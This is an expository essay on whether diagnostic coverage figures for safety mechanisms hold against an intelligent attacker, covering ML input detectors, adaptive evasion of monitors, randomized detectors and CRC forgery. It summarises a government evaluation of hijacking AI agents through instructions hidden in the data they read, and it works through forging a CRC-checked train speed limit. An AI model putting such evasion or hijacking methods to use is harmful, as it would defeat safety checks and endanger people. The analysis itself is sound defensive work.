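# Whether diagnostic coverage claims can hold against an intelligent adversary

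## What does a diagnostic coverage figure claim?

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a safety mechanism detects, usually given as a percentage. Engineers quote it for error-correcting memory, processors that run each calculation twice, and sensors that test themselves. They then use it in calculating whether a braking system or a chemical plant is safe enough to operate.

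Diagnostic coverage is a term from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning control systems. The field's general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. In an introductory guide for users of its microcontrollers, the chipmaker Infineon stresses that no system is completely safe and that functional safety aims to reduce risk to a level society accepts. Engineers begin with the hazards, derive a safety goal from each one and assign each goal a level of strictness. The levels are called safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, which numbers them 1 to 4, and automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) in ISO 26262, which letters them A to D, with D the strictest.

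A safety mechanism is a technical measure that detects or controls faults so that the system stays in, or reaches, a safe state. The coverage figure includes only dangerous failures, such as a pressure switch that sticks and never shuts a plant down. It leaves out safe failures, such as the same switch shutting the plant down for no reason.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Hardware fails at random as parts wear out and alpha particles or neutrons flip bits in chips. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of identical parts fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers express in FIT (failures per billion hours).

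A systematic fault is a flaw in the design or manufacture, such as a wrong line of code. Software in the same state gives the same wrong output for the same input every time. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is why existing standards set no probability targets for software. The standards call for a disciplined development process instead.

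Functional safety covers both kinds of fault, but the definitions of diagnostic coverage mention only hardware. Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage* reproduces the wording of IEC 61508, which defines it as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from automatic diagnostic tests. The first edition of ISO 26262, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control.

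A trained neural network's failures are systematic, because it makes the same mistake each time it is shown the same image. The probability of a mistake therefore depends on how often such images reach the camera. Kläs and colleagues think that probability is still worth forecasting, since a trained model very likely retains some faults and statistical testing can estimate how often operation will trigger them. Without this argument, there would be no basis for giving a machine learning monitor a coverage figure.

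### The formula

Suppose that dangerous failures fall into classes, that class $i$ occurs at rate $\lambda_i$, and that the mechanism detects a fraction $c_i$ of it. Then

$$DC = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i c_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

and the rate of dangerous failures that slip through is

$$\lambda_{\text{residual}} = (1 - DC)\sum_i \lambda_i .$$

Coverage is therefore an average, with the failure rates as weights. A mechanism can be poor at a rare class and still score well.

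The residual rate is what the system designer needs. In an architecture without redundancy, Infineon's guide equates it with the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, for which IEC 61508 sets targets. By convention, coverage is divided into three bands: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). For a chip with 1,000 FIT of dangerous failures, these leave 400, 100 and 10 FIT, so raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the residual rate by a factor of ten. Only the high band meets the requirement of safety integrity level 3 for a function in continuous operation, which is a rate below 100 FIT.

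Diagnostic coverage is unrelated to test coverage. Branch coverage, for example, is the percentage of a program's branches that a test executes, and it doesn't involve failure rates.

### Where the numbers come from

The usual method is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis. The analyst lists the ways each part of a design can fail and takes the failure rates from a component database calibrated with field data. For each failure mode, the analyst decides whether the effect is dangerous and what fraction of the failures the diagnostics would catch, then adds up the rates. An annex to part 6 of the IEC standard gives a worked example.

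Fault injection supplies evidence for the detected fractions. Engineers force a bit to flip or a signal to stick, in simulation or on the device, and count how many of these faults raise an alarm. If 990 of 1,000 injected bit flips raise an alarm, $c_i$ for that class is about 0.99. The experiment doesn't measure $\lambda_i$, because the engineers chose how many faults to inject.

Several assumptions hold the result together:

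- The fault classes are known. A failure mode that nobody listed appears in neither sum, so leaving out a mode that the diagnostics would miss *raises* the figure.
- The rates are stable. Constant failure rates apply only during a part's useful life, which for some electrolytic capacitors is about ten years, and maintenance practice shifts them too.
- Faults do not react to the detector. Their chance of landing where it is blind depends on physics alone.

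An example in the vocabulary of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), illustrates the last assumption. Two processors run in lockstep, and a comparator checks their outputs every cycle. The comparator misses a failure only if both processors fail in exactly the same way. Independent wear rarely causes this. A common cause can, but engineers analyse common causes separately. The calculation does not account for an attacker who could cause identical failures on purpose.

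### What input detectors do

An input detector examines a machine learning model's input, or the model's response to it, and raises an alarm if the input looks untrustworthy. Some detectors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data, such as fog for a model trained on clear days or an animal for a model trained only on cars and people. Others look for adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail.

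*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. One approach runs the raw input through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds images like those in its training data well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Another approach records the activity of the model's inner layers on training data and measures how far a new input departs from that pattern. The methods that need the least computation read the model's own confidence score, but neural networks are often confident when wrong. A common test for adversarial inputs is to alter the image slightly, for example by compressing it, and see whether the model's answer changes, on the assumption that a small alteration should not change the answer for a genuine image.

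In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a very simple detector for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them lies at the extremes of its range in the training set. This detector is unlikely to stop an adversarial input. Dario and colleagues class adversarial inputs as errors on ordinary-looking data, not as out-of-distribution inputs, and think they can be caught, if at all, by monitoring the model's behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues likewise warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors.

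Nearly all of these methods give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad test inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of good inputs that do. Moving the threshold to catch more bad inputs also causes more false alarms. A common summary figure is the detection rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of good inputs. That works for comparing methods in a research paper, but on a camera that delivers 30 images a second it means an average of 1.5 false alarms per second of ordinary driving. A deployed detector needs a threshold that causes far fewer false alarms, so its detection rate will usually be lower than the published one.

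### From detection rate to coverage

A detection rate can easily turn into a coverage claim. To test a detector, researchers add noise or fog to images, mix in objects from another dataset, or run an attack on the test set. Ferreira and colleagues remark that this "can be seen as fault injection". The model's error then replaces the hardware failure and the detector replaces the safety mechanism, so the detection rate looks like the $c_i$ in the formula.

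The analogy is imperfect in a few ways. One is that the denominators differ, because coverage counts dangerous failures, whereas many detector studies count unusual inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise some researchers for treating "unusual" and "unsafe" as the same thing. A model may handle an unusual input well and fail on a familiar one. Ferreira and colleagues argue for scoring detectors on the model's actual errors. This solves part of the problem, but a harmless error, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, still counts as much as a missed pedestrian.

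A coverage figure also depends on how much weight each condition gets. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions at three severities to 2,212 images, which gives fifteen groups of equal size. That is a sensible design for an experiment, but nobody expects heavy fog and mild sensor noise to occur equally often on approach to a runway. Coverage should weight each condition by how often it occurs in operation, but a detection rate averaged over these images uses the weights set by the test designer.

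A hardware diagnostic gets credit for detecting a fault because its alarm also brings the system to a safe state in time. For a car that relies on a camera, the fallback is often to hand control to the driver or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway.

### A proposal to credit a monitor

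*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) explicitly claims diagnostic coverage. In its framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and software turns the rule into a small monitor that watches the model's inputs and outputs. Yang and Wang prefer this to statistical methods such as out-of-distribution detectors, which they consider too dependent on the particular model and dataset to give firm guarantees.

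They tested the monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, the model failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures (93.5%). In one of these, low sun blinded the camera and the model lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, which the monitor flagged because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. In the two failures it missed, the model had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover.

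Yang and Wang propose treating the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. A model with an ASIL D task would run alongside a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and the monitor would provide "the necessary diagnostic coverage".

The engineering seems reasonable, and a simple monitor that engineers can inspect is surely better than none. The 93.5% is much weaker as a coverage figure. It is a ratio of counts, not rates, from scenarios that the experimenters made up. The sample is also small. Yang and Wang give an exact 95% confidence interval for the false alarms (up to 3.6%) but none for the detections. The same method applied to 29 out of 31 gives roughly 79% to 99%, which is from below the medium band to the edge of the high one. They also logged failures as violations of the same safety property they had used to build the monitor, so some of the agreement between the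 monitor and the logged failures is due to the set-up.

The appeal to ASILs does not support the coverage figure either. Splitting a requirement between two independent elements at lower levels is an established technique, but ISO notes that it does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, which are the ones diagnostic coverage is used to meet. Yang and Wang acknowledge that their evidence is narrow (one simulator, one model and one family of rules) and that the monitor is only as good as its specification.

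### The missing sample

Kläs and colleagues, who want runtime monitors to count in the numbers, raise a more basic problem. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The probability that it misses a sign without warning must not exceed 0.002, and they ask for 99.99% confidence in the statistics. They then work out how much credit to give various detectors.

A diagnostic coverage claim is straightforward to justify within its intended scope. A test set of 100,000 images with stop signs yields about 200 failures. If a detector flags 85 of them, the observed detection rate is 42.5%, and the rate defensible at the required confidence is about 30%. This calculation is valid because the test images are a representative sample of German roads.

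No such sample exists for inputs outside the scope. The car may cross into France, the authorities may redesign the sign, or something unforeseen may happen. Kläs and colleagues regard these inputs as infinitely many and impossible to test representatively, so they assume that the model fails on all of them. Detectors for such inputs are hard to test for the same reason, since their designers only have examples from inside the scope. The designers can measure the false alarm rate on those examples and compare detectors on a benchmark, but they can't get an absolute detection rate. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these detectors as a "last line of defense", but consider it questionable to include them in a quantitative argument.

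Hardware engineers do not have a complete list of faults either, but they have physical theories of how parts fail and decades of returned components to check their lists against. There is no comparable theory of "everything unlike the training data". Hodge and colleagues take a similar view of data, arguing that a probabilistic assessment is unlikely to establish good coverage when there is a long tail of unseen scenarios.

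The objection still allows a partial claim. In the stop sign example, Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of all out-of-scope cases are drives abroad, and that a check of the GPS position catches 99% of them. That gives a detection rate of 49.5% for out-of-scope use as a whole, which is defensible because it counts only a kind of case that can be named and measured, and assumes no detection for the rest.

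### A worked example

The following case and its figures are invented. An input detector checks the images from a car's emergency braking camera. An input is dangerous if the camera's model would fail to detect an obstacle that the car has to brake for. When the detector raises an alarm, the car falls back on radar and slows down.

| Dangerous input | Rate per million hours | Share detected | Detected per million hours | Missed per million hours |
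|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 60 | 99% | 59.4 | 0.6 |
| Lens dirt | 30 | 98% | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| Unusual objects | 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | 94.8% | 94.8 | 5.2 |

Coverage is 94.8%, which is in the medium band, and the residual rate is 5.2 missed dangerous inputs per million hours. Unusual objects make up a tenth of the dangerous inputs but more than three quarters of the missed ones.

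The coverage figure changes with the class weights even though the detector stays the same. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, coverage would be 85.7%. If unusual objects became twice as common, say because the car was sold in a new country, coverage would fall to 91.6% and the residual rate would rise to 9.2.

The 60% is also the entry that Kläs and colleagues would remove. Engineers can reproduce glare and dirt and photograph them thousands of times, but the 60% comes from whatever odd objects the test team happened to collect. Coverage is 88.8% with no credit for that row, just under the medium band, and 98.8% with full credit. The evidence does not show where in that range the true value lies.

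The detector in this example is deterministic, so a given image either always trips the alarm or never does. The 60% figure therefore describes the mix of objects that appear on the road. About six in ten of them trip the alarm, and the detector will miss the others every time they appear in the same view.

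## What happens to the figure when an attacker chooses the fault?

An attacker who wants to crash the car in the braking example will look for one of the four in ten unusual objects that the detector always misses, rather than pick one at random from those on the road. The coverage formula cannot account for this because its weights reflect how often each fault occurs by chance.

An attacker can cause the same faults as ageing or manufacturing defects. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built into hardware, interprets one set of fault injection experiments both as accidental faults and as the work of an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage or fires a laser at it. For ageing, the useful number is the fraction of faults that no test of the output would detect, while for an attacker it is the number of faults they must place.

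### Average and worst case

Let $d(x)$ be the probability that the detector raises an alarm on a dangerous input $x$. Average coverage is the expected value of $d(x)$ when chance draws $x$ from a distribution $P$:

$$C_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[d(x)]$$

Diagnostic coverage is this quantity with $P$ set by the failure rates. An attacker replaces the draw with a choice. Let $R$ be the set of dangerous inputs that a stated attacker can both find and produce. Worst-case coverage is then

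$$C_{\text{worst}} = \min_{x \in R} d(x)$$

Worst-case coverage does not depend on $P$, so it no longer matters how rare an input is. For a deterministic detector, $d(x)$ is always 0 or 1, so worst-case coverage is either 0% or 100%. A deterministic detector that catches 99.99% of dangerous inputs and one that catches 60% both have a worst-case coverage of 0% if the attacker can reach even one input that each misses.

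A coverage claim has to state what the attacker can do, because no detector helps against someone who can do anything, such as cut the alarm wire. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) sets a "fault budget", the maximum number of faults the attacker can inject during one run of a program. For images, the usual limit is how much the attacker may change the pixels.

Research on image classifiers uses the same pair of measures. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) computes the probability that a classifier keeps its answer when random noise disturbs an image. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise measure that ignores the worst disturbances as long as their total probability stays below a chosen fraction, say 1%. This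 measure is sensible for chance disturbances, but an attacker would look for the ones it ignores.

Random and chosen faults can differ widely in their effects in hardware too. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that random faults injected into two production driving systems, from Nvidia and Baidu, rarely caused a hazard. The study therefore used machine learning to pick the faults and traffic scenes most likely to violate a safety condition. A random campaign may fairly test how such a system copes with stray neutrons, but it will seldom hit the faults an attacker would want.

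Averages can still be meaningful when someone acts on purpose. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability is the right tool because, although the attacker may know exactly what they are doing, the system's owner does not know who will attack, how or when. They write the detection of network intrusions as a weighted average over possible attacks, as in the first formula above. They also point out that attackers control the weights and may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. The average is therefore valid only for one mix of attacks, which changes when someone discovers a blind spot.

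### Three conditions for zero

A fixed detector has a worst-case coverage of zero if three conditions hold:

1. Its blind region contains a dangerous input.
2. The attacker can produce that input.
3. The attacker can find it.

If all three conditions hold, $R$ contains an input with $d(x) = 0$, the lowest possible probability. For a deterministic detector, the converse is also true. If no input meets all three conditions, the detector catches everything this attacker can do, although a stronger attacker might still evade it.

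In *Quantitative Metrics and Risk Assessment*, Hughes and Cybenko (2013) give a very similar list for computer security in general. They hold that an attack succeeds exactly when the system has a weakness, the attacker has access to it and the attacker can exploit it. They pair each element with a remedy: removing functions that the system doesn't need, moving critical parts out of the attacker's reach, and changing the defences so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

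A defender who wants to claim more than zero has to refute at least one condition, and the evidence differs for each.

**The blind region.** Refuting the first condition takes a proof or an exhaustive check. A 64-bit word has only 64 possible single-bit errors, so an engineer can try them all. Software under a fault budget is harder to check, but symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of specific values, can in principle cover every case within the budget. Random testing cannot rule out a blind region. If a detector catches all of 10,000 randomly drawn dangerous images, its average miss rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the images it misses could still be too many to list.

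The faults an attacker can cause depend on their access to the sensor. Someone who can only leave objects on the road cannot set individual pixels, and the camera will see those objects from changing distances and in changing light. Engineers can build the best known attack objects and film them, but a negative result can go out of date when someone finds a new attack. Stickers and paint fool cameras but barely affect lidar, which measures shape with laser pulses. Attackers had fooled lidar by shooting lasers at it, but nobody had shown that this would also fool a camera-based system. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) then showed that a single object could deceive both sensors if its shape was altered, although earlier results had made it reasonable to conclude that none could.

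**Search.** The best evidence against the third condition is a proof that finding a missed input would require solving a problem believed to be infeasible, as in cryptography. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether machine learning could be protected in this way and formally defines such protection. It also cites an earlier, discouraging result: if the input's features are statistically independent and the attacker is limited only in how many can be changed, an efficient algorithm can find adversarial inputs by changing a small share of them.

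A Bloom filter is a simpler case in which the link to cryptography is provable. It is a compact record of a set, used to check whether an item belongs, and it occasionally gives a wrong "yes". *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014) considers an attacker who queries the filter to find items that it wrongly accepts. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If no such functions existed, the attacker could find a set and random choices that would have produced the filter's answers, and use them to predict its errors. A filter that resists such attackers therefore depends on cryptographic hardness, and an ordinary trained detector has no cryptographic component.

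A failed search by the defender's own test team is much weaker evidence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn that the most obvious way to set up the search often makes a detector look far more robust than it is.

### The braking camera under attack

When dangerous inputs arrive by chance, the detector in the braking example catches 94.8% of them. Suppose an attacker can choose only the class of input. They know the detector is worse at unusual objects than at glare or dirt, so they take whatever unusual object is available and put it in the road. Detection falls to 60%, the lowest rate of any class.

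Suppose next that the attacker can try again, each time with a new object drawn independently from the same mix, and that alarms cost them nothing. The detector catches all of $n$ objects with probability $0.6^n$, so at least one gets past with probability

$$1 - 0.6^n$$

An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 92% chance of evading detection at least once. With a better detector the attacker needs more attempts, but the chance still rises with each one. If glare were as easy to produce and vary, the attacker would reach the same 92% chance after about 254 attempts, even with a 99% detection rate.

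Trying the same object again in the same view gives the same result, because the detector is deterministic. An alarm that brought the police would probably end the series before the fifth attempt.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong as well. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests that repeatedly attacked an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in the data it read. Attacks aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 80%. If every attempt had been independent, with a 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion series. The tasks evidently differed a great deal, and repetition helped little with some of them. Similarly, an attacker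 whose three odd objects all trip the alarm gains nothing by trying them again.

An attacker does best by searching in advance for an object the detector misses. They test objects on their own copy of the detector and use only one it misses, so the detection rate on the road is 0% at the first attempt. Random search is enough. If the detector catches a fraction $c$ of the objects, finding one it misses takes $1/(1-c)$ tests on average, which is 2.5 tests at 60%, 100 at 99% and 10,000 at 99.99%. An attacker who can simulate the camera image could run the 10,000 tests automatically.

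| What the attacker can do | Detection |
|---|---|
| Nothing (inputs arrive by chance) | 94.8% |
| Choose the class | 60% |
| Draw five unusual objects, without penalty | 8% chance that all five trip the alarm |
| Search for a missed object in advance | 0% |

Effort is a more informative measure for the last row. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) treat "adversary effort" as the security counterpart of time to failure, and measure it as the number of attempts an attacker needs for a given chance of success. Their example is an industrial motor controller whose encryption keys never change. An attacker can record a few messages and then spend months or years working on them elsewhere without triggering an alarm. Raising coverage from 99% to 99.99% makes this attacker's search a hundred times longer, but the detection rate once the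 search is finished is still zero.

### What the attacker knows

To test objects at home, the attacker needs something to test them on. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- **Unaware of the detector.** The attacker builds inputs that fool the model and gives no thought to the alarm.
- **Aware of its type.** The attacker knows the method and how the engineers trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
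- **Full access.** The attacker knows the detector's parameters and can search for inputs that fool the model and the detector together.

An adaptive attacker is one at either of the last two levels. Knowledge affects only the third condition, since the blind region and the attacker's physical means stay the same. At the middle level, the attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, finds inputs that evade it and hopes they will also evade the real one. This often works because separately trained networks tend to share weaknesses.

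Cao and colleagues note that an attacker could gain full access by buying or renting a car and reverse engineering its software, or by targeting a car that runs open-source code.

A detection rate measured with standard attacks applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector, and the rate can be far lower against those who do. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on handwritten digits caught about 98% of attacks from an unaware attacker and none from an attacker with full access. CAISI saw a similar effect with its AI agent, which had become more resistant to known attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the strongest new attack developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

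An attack that fails with full access will also fail with less knowledge. A worst-case claim should therefore rest on tests that give the attacker full access, unless the defender has a good argument that attackers cannot get it.

### Choosing a detector at random

So far the detector has been fixed, so the attacker can learn its behaviour in advance. A defender who chooses the detector at random and keeps the choice secret can sometimes do better.

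Suppose a car has two detectors, A and B, but enough computing power to run only one on each image. Attack $a$ evades detector A and attack $b$ evades detector B. The table gives the detection rates.

| | Attack $a$ | Attack $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Car runs A | 0% | 100% |
| Car runs B | 100% | 0% |

If the attacker knows which detector is running, they pick the attack that evades it and detection is 0%. If the car instead runs A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, it catches attack $a$ with probability $1-q$ and attack $b$ with probability $q$. The attacker uses the attack that is less likely to be caught, so worst-case coverage is $\min(q, 1-q)$, which peaks at 50% when $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as they cannot predict which detector will run. The defender cannot get above 50%, because an attacker who picks each attack with probability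 $\tfrac{1}{2}$ is caught half the time whichever detector is running.

This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and 50% is its value. The result depends on several details:

- The car has to draw again for each attempt. If the manufacturer drew once per car, an attacker who failed with $a$ would know that $b$ will work.
- Repetition still helps the attacker. With a fresh draw each time, at least one of five attempts gets past with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, about 97%.
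- No attack may evade both detectors. If one does, the value of the game is zero however the car chooses.
- Running both detectors at once would catch both attacks. Random choice only makes sense when the system cannot afford this, for instance because of the computing time or the extra false alarms.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove a more general result for classifiers. In their game, the defender picks a classifier, and the attacker then makes small changes to its inputs, with a small penalty for each change. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because if the defender retrains against the best current attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case error. The improvement can be slight. In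 their toy example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after retraining, and 6.5 on average against an even mixture.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the game always has approximate equilibria when the attacker and defender may both randomise. There is therefore a definite best worst-case performance, which the defender can approach as closely as they like, but it may still be too low to be useful in a safety argument.

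### Two detectors and one attack

Where the hardware allows it, running both detectors looks like the obvious solution. If each misses 10% of dangerous inputs and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%. The product is often wrong even without an attacker, because some inputs are hard for every detector. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that A and B miss input $x$, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be their averages over all inputs. If the misses are independent for each particular input, Littlewood and Strigini give the joint miss rate as

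$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same inputs. It can also be negative, which is ideal, because each detector then tends to catch the inputs that the other misses.

Suppose that 5% of dangerous inputs are built by an attacker to evade both detectors, and that the rest behave as before. Each detector's miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The product of the two new rates is 2.1%, but the true joint miss rate is 5.95%, nearly three times as high. If all the dangerous inputs come from this attacker, both detectors miss everything. The covariance is then zero, since $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ no longer vary, and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct joint rate of 100%. Using the original 10% figures would still give the wrong answer, because they came from a different population of inputs.

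Two detectors joined by the rule "raise an alarm if either does" act as a single detector that misses only the faults both miss. The three conditions apply to those faults, so adding a detector defeats the attacker only if they can't find and produce a dangerous fault that both detectors miss.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this on three detectors designed independently by different teams. They combined the model and all three detectors into one mathematical function and searched for inputs that fooled them all. Fooling the undefended model took an average change of 0.11, a distance summed over the image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Evading the three detectors as well took 0.18, which is still invisible to the eye. The increase is small partly because the detectors' blind regions overlap. Inputs built to evade just one detector also evaded another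 in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

The same thing can happen with physical sensors. Designers of self-driving cars combine cameras and lidar, assuming that at least one will be right, and many researchers had treated this as a general defence against attacks. Cao and colleagues adjusted the shape of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until neither sensor's software recognised an obstacle. The result looked like a slightly worn or broken cone. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests based on recorded road scenes. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. When they printed an object and drove past it with a real lidar, the software missed it in 107 of 108 frames.

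The car in the braking example falls back on radar when the alarm sounds, but radar may not be independent either. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an attack that uses a single type of object to fool lidar, camera and radar together.

Multiplying probabilities can still be valid against an attacker who has to solve separate problems. The motor controller that Gashi and colleagues studied has three encrypted channels, and the attacker must break two of them to send false commands. If all three use the same key, an attacker who has tried a tenth of the possible keys has a 10% chance of controlling the machine. If each channel has its own independently chosen key and the attacker has tried a tenth of the possible keys on each, the chance of having found at least two is 2.8%. Multiplication works here because finding one key doesn't help the attacker find the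 others. A flaw in the encryption method itself would let the attacker break all three channels at once.

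## Why do checksums fail against an attacker when keyed codes do not?

When a trackside computer sends a train its speed limit, interference may flip some of the bits, and an attacker on the same network may flip others on purpose. The sender therefore adds check bits to help the receiver notice changes. Unlike the images that an input detector misses, the errors that such a check misses can be listed exactly, so an engineer can calculate both its average and its worst-case coverage.

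### How a cyclic redundancy check works

The usual check in industrial networks is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). It treats a string of bits as a polynomial, so 1011 stands for $x^3+x+1$. Addition works bit by bit without carrying, so $1+1=0$.

Sender and receiver agree on a generator polynomial $g(x)$ of degree $r$. The sender shifts the message $m(x)$ left by $r$ places, divides it by $g(x)$ and writes the remainder into the empty places. The result is a codeword

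$$c(x) = x^r m(x) + \big(x^r m(x) \bmod g(x)\big)$$

which is an exact multiple of $g(x)$. The receiver divides whatever arrives by $g(x)$ and accepts it if nothing is left over.

Suppose the network adds an error pattern $e(x)$, with a 1 wherever a bit flips. The codeword leaves no remainder, so

$$(c(x) + e(x)) \bmod g(x) = e(x) \bmod g(x).$$

Whatever the message is, the receiver misses a non-zero error pattern $e(x)$ exactly when it is a multiple of the generator polynomial $g(x)$, so the undetected error patterns are the non-zero codewords. This follows from linearity, because the sum of two codewords is always another codeword.

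With the generator $x^3+x+1$, four data bits and three check bits make a 7-bit code with 16 codewords. Of the 127 non-zero error patterns, the code misses the 15 that are themselves codewords and detects the other 112, or about 88%. One of the patterns it misses is the generator, 0001011. For example, the data 1010 are sent as 1010011. Adding 0001011 gives 1011000, the correct codeword for the data 1011. The same addition works on all 16 messages, so an attacker can use it without reading the message first.

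An attacker who can read the message has more control. Suppose the four data bits give a speed limit in steps of 20 km/h. A limit of 40 km/h is 0010 and travels as 0010110. To turn it into 240 km/h (1100), the attacker has to add 1110 to the data. The check bits for 1110 are 100, so the attacker adds 1110100 to the message in transit. The train receives 1100010, which passes the check.

Real CRCs are longer and often start the division from an agreed value, or include data that both ends know but never transmit, such as a connection number. These constants cancel out when the attacker adds a pattern, so the attack still works. A second CRC with a different generator doesn't stop the attack either, because the attacker can work out the change to make to each CRC.

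The eight-byte payloads "plumless" and "buckeroo" differ in 22 bits but have the same check value under a common 32-bit CRC. *Estimating Residual Error Probability of Data Communication in Safety Critical Systems* (Srinivasan, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) uses the pair to show that an accidental match is possible. Because the code is linear, flipping the same 22 bits in any other eight-byte payload also leaves its CRC unchanged.

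### One code, three detection rates

The 88% assumes that all error patterns are equally likely. Engineers more often use the binary symmetric channel, a model in which each bit flips independently with probability $p$. Of the non-zero codewords in the 7-bit code, seven contain three 1s, seven contain four and one contains seven. The probability that a message arrives with an undetected error is therefore

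$$R(p) = 7p^3(1-p)^4 + 7p^4(1-p)^3 + p^7.$$

This is the code's residual error probability. No codeword has only one or two 1s, so the code always catches one-bit and two-bit errors, which are by far the most common when $p$ is small.

| Source of the errors | Share of corrupted messages detected |
|---|---|
| Each bit flips with probability 1% | 99.99% |
| Each bit flips with probability 50% | 88.2% |
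| An attacker picks the pattern | 0% |

### Residual error probability in industrial protocols

IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2021), sets the general rules for safety messages on factory networks. It follows the "black channel" approach, in which designers do not rely on the network and put the safety checks in the devices at each end. They calculate the residual error probability, multiply it by the number of messages per hour and the number of receivers, and compare the result with what the safety integrity level allows. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, communication should account for no more than 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. Level 3 allows 100 FIT, so the limit for communication is 1 FIT.

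OPC UA Safety, a protocol for machine-to-machine communication, shows how such a number is calculated. OPC Foundation's *Probabilistic considerations* gives an upper limit of $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$, a little less than twice $2^{-32}$, for the probability that a corrupted message passes the protocol's 32-bit CRC. The limit comes from calculations for every relevant message length and every relevant value of $p$ up to 0.5. All these cases must be checked because, at some lengths that the protocol does not support, the probability is several orders of magnitude higher, and it does not peak at the largest $p$.

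The protocol also makes a safety function practically unusable if communication errors occur more than once in a set interval of 6, 60 or 600 minutes, so designers can assume an upper limit on the error rate. At one error per hour, the rate of undetected errors is $4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, or 0.4 FIT.

This calculation uses the worst value of $p$ but still averages over the error patterns that each $p$ produces. If an attacker alters messages by adding a codeword, every altered message passes the check, and the limit on the error rate never takes effect because the receiver detects no errors. Neither document claims that the calculation holds against an attacker. IEC 61784-3 sets no security requirements, and the OPC Foundation's *Security policy* calls for a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished application.

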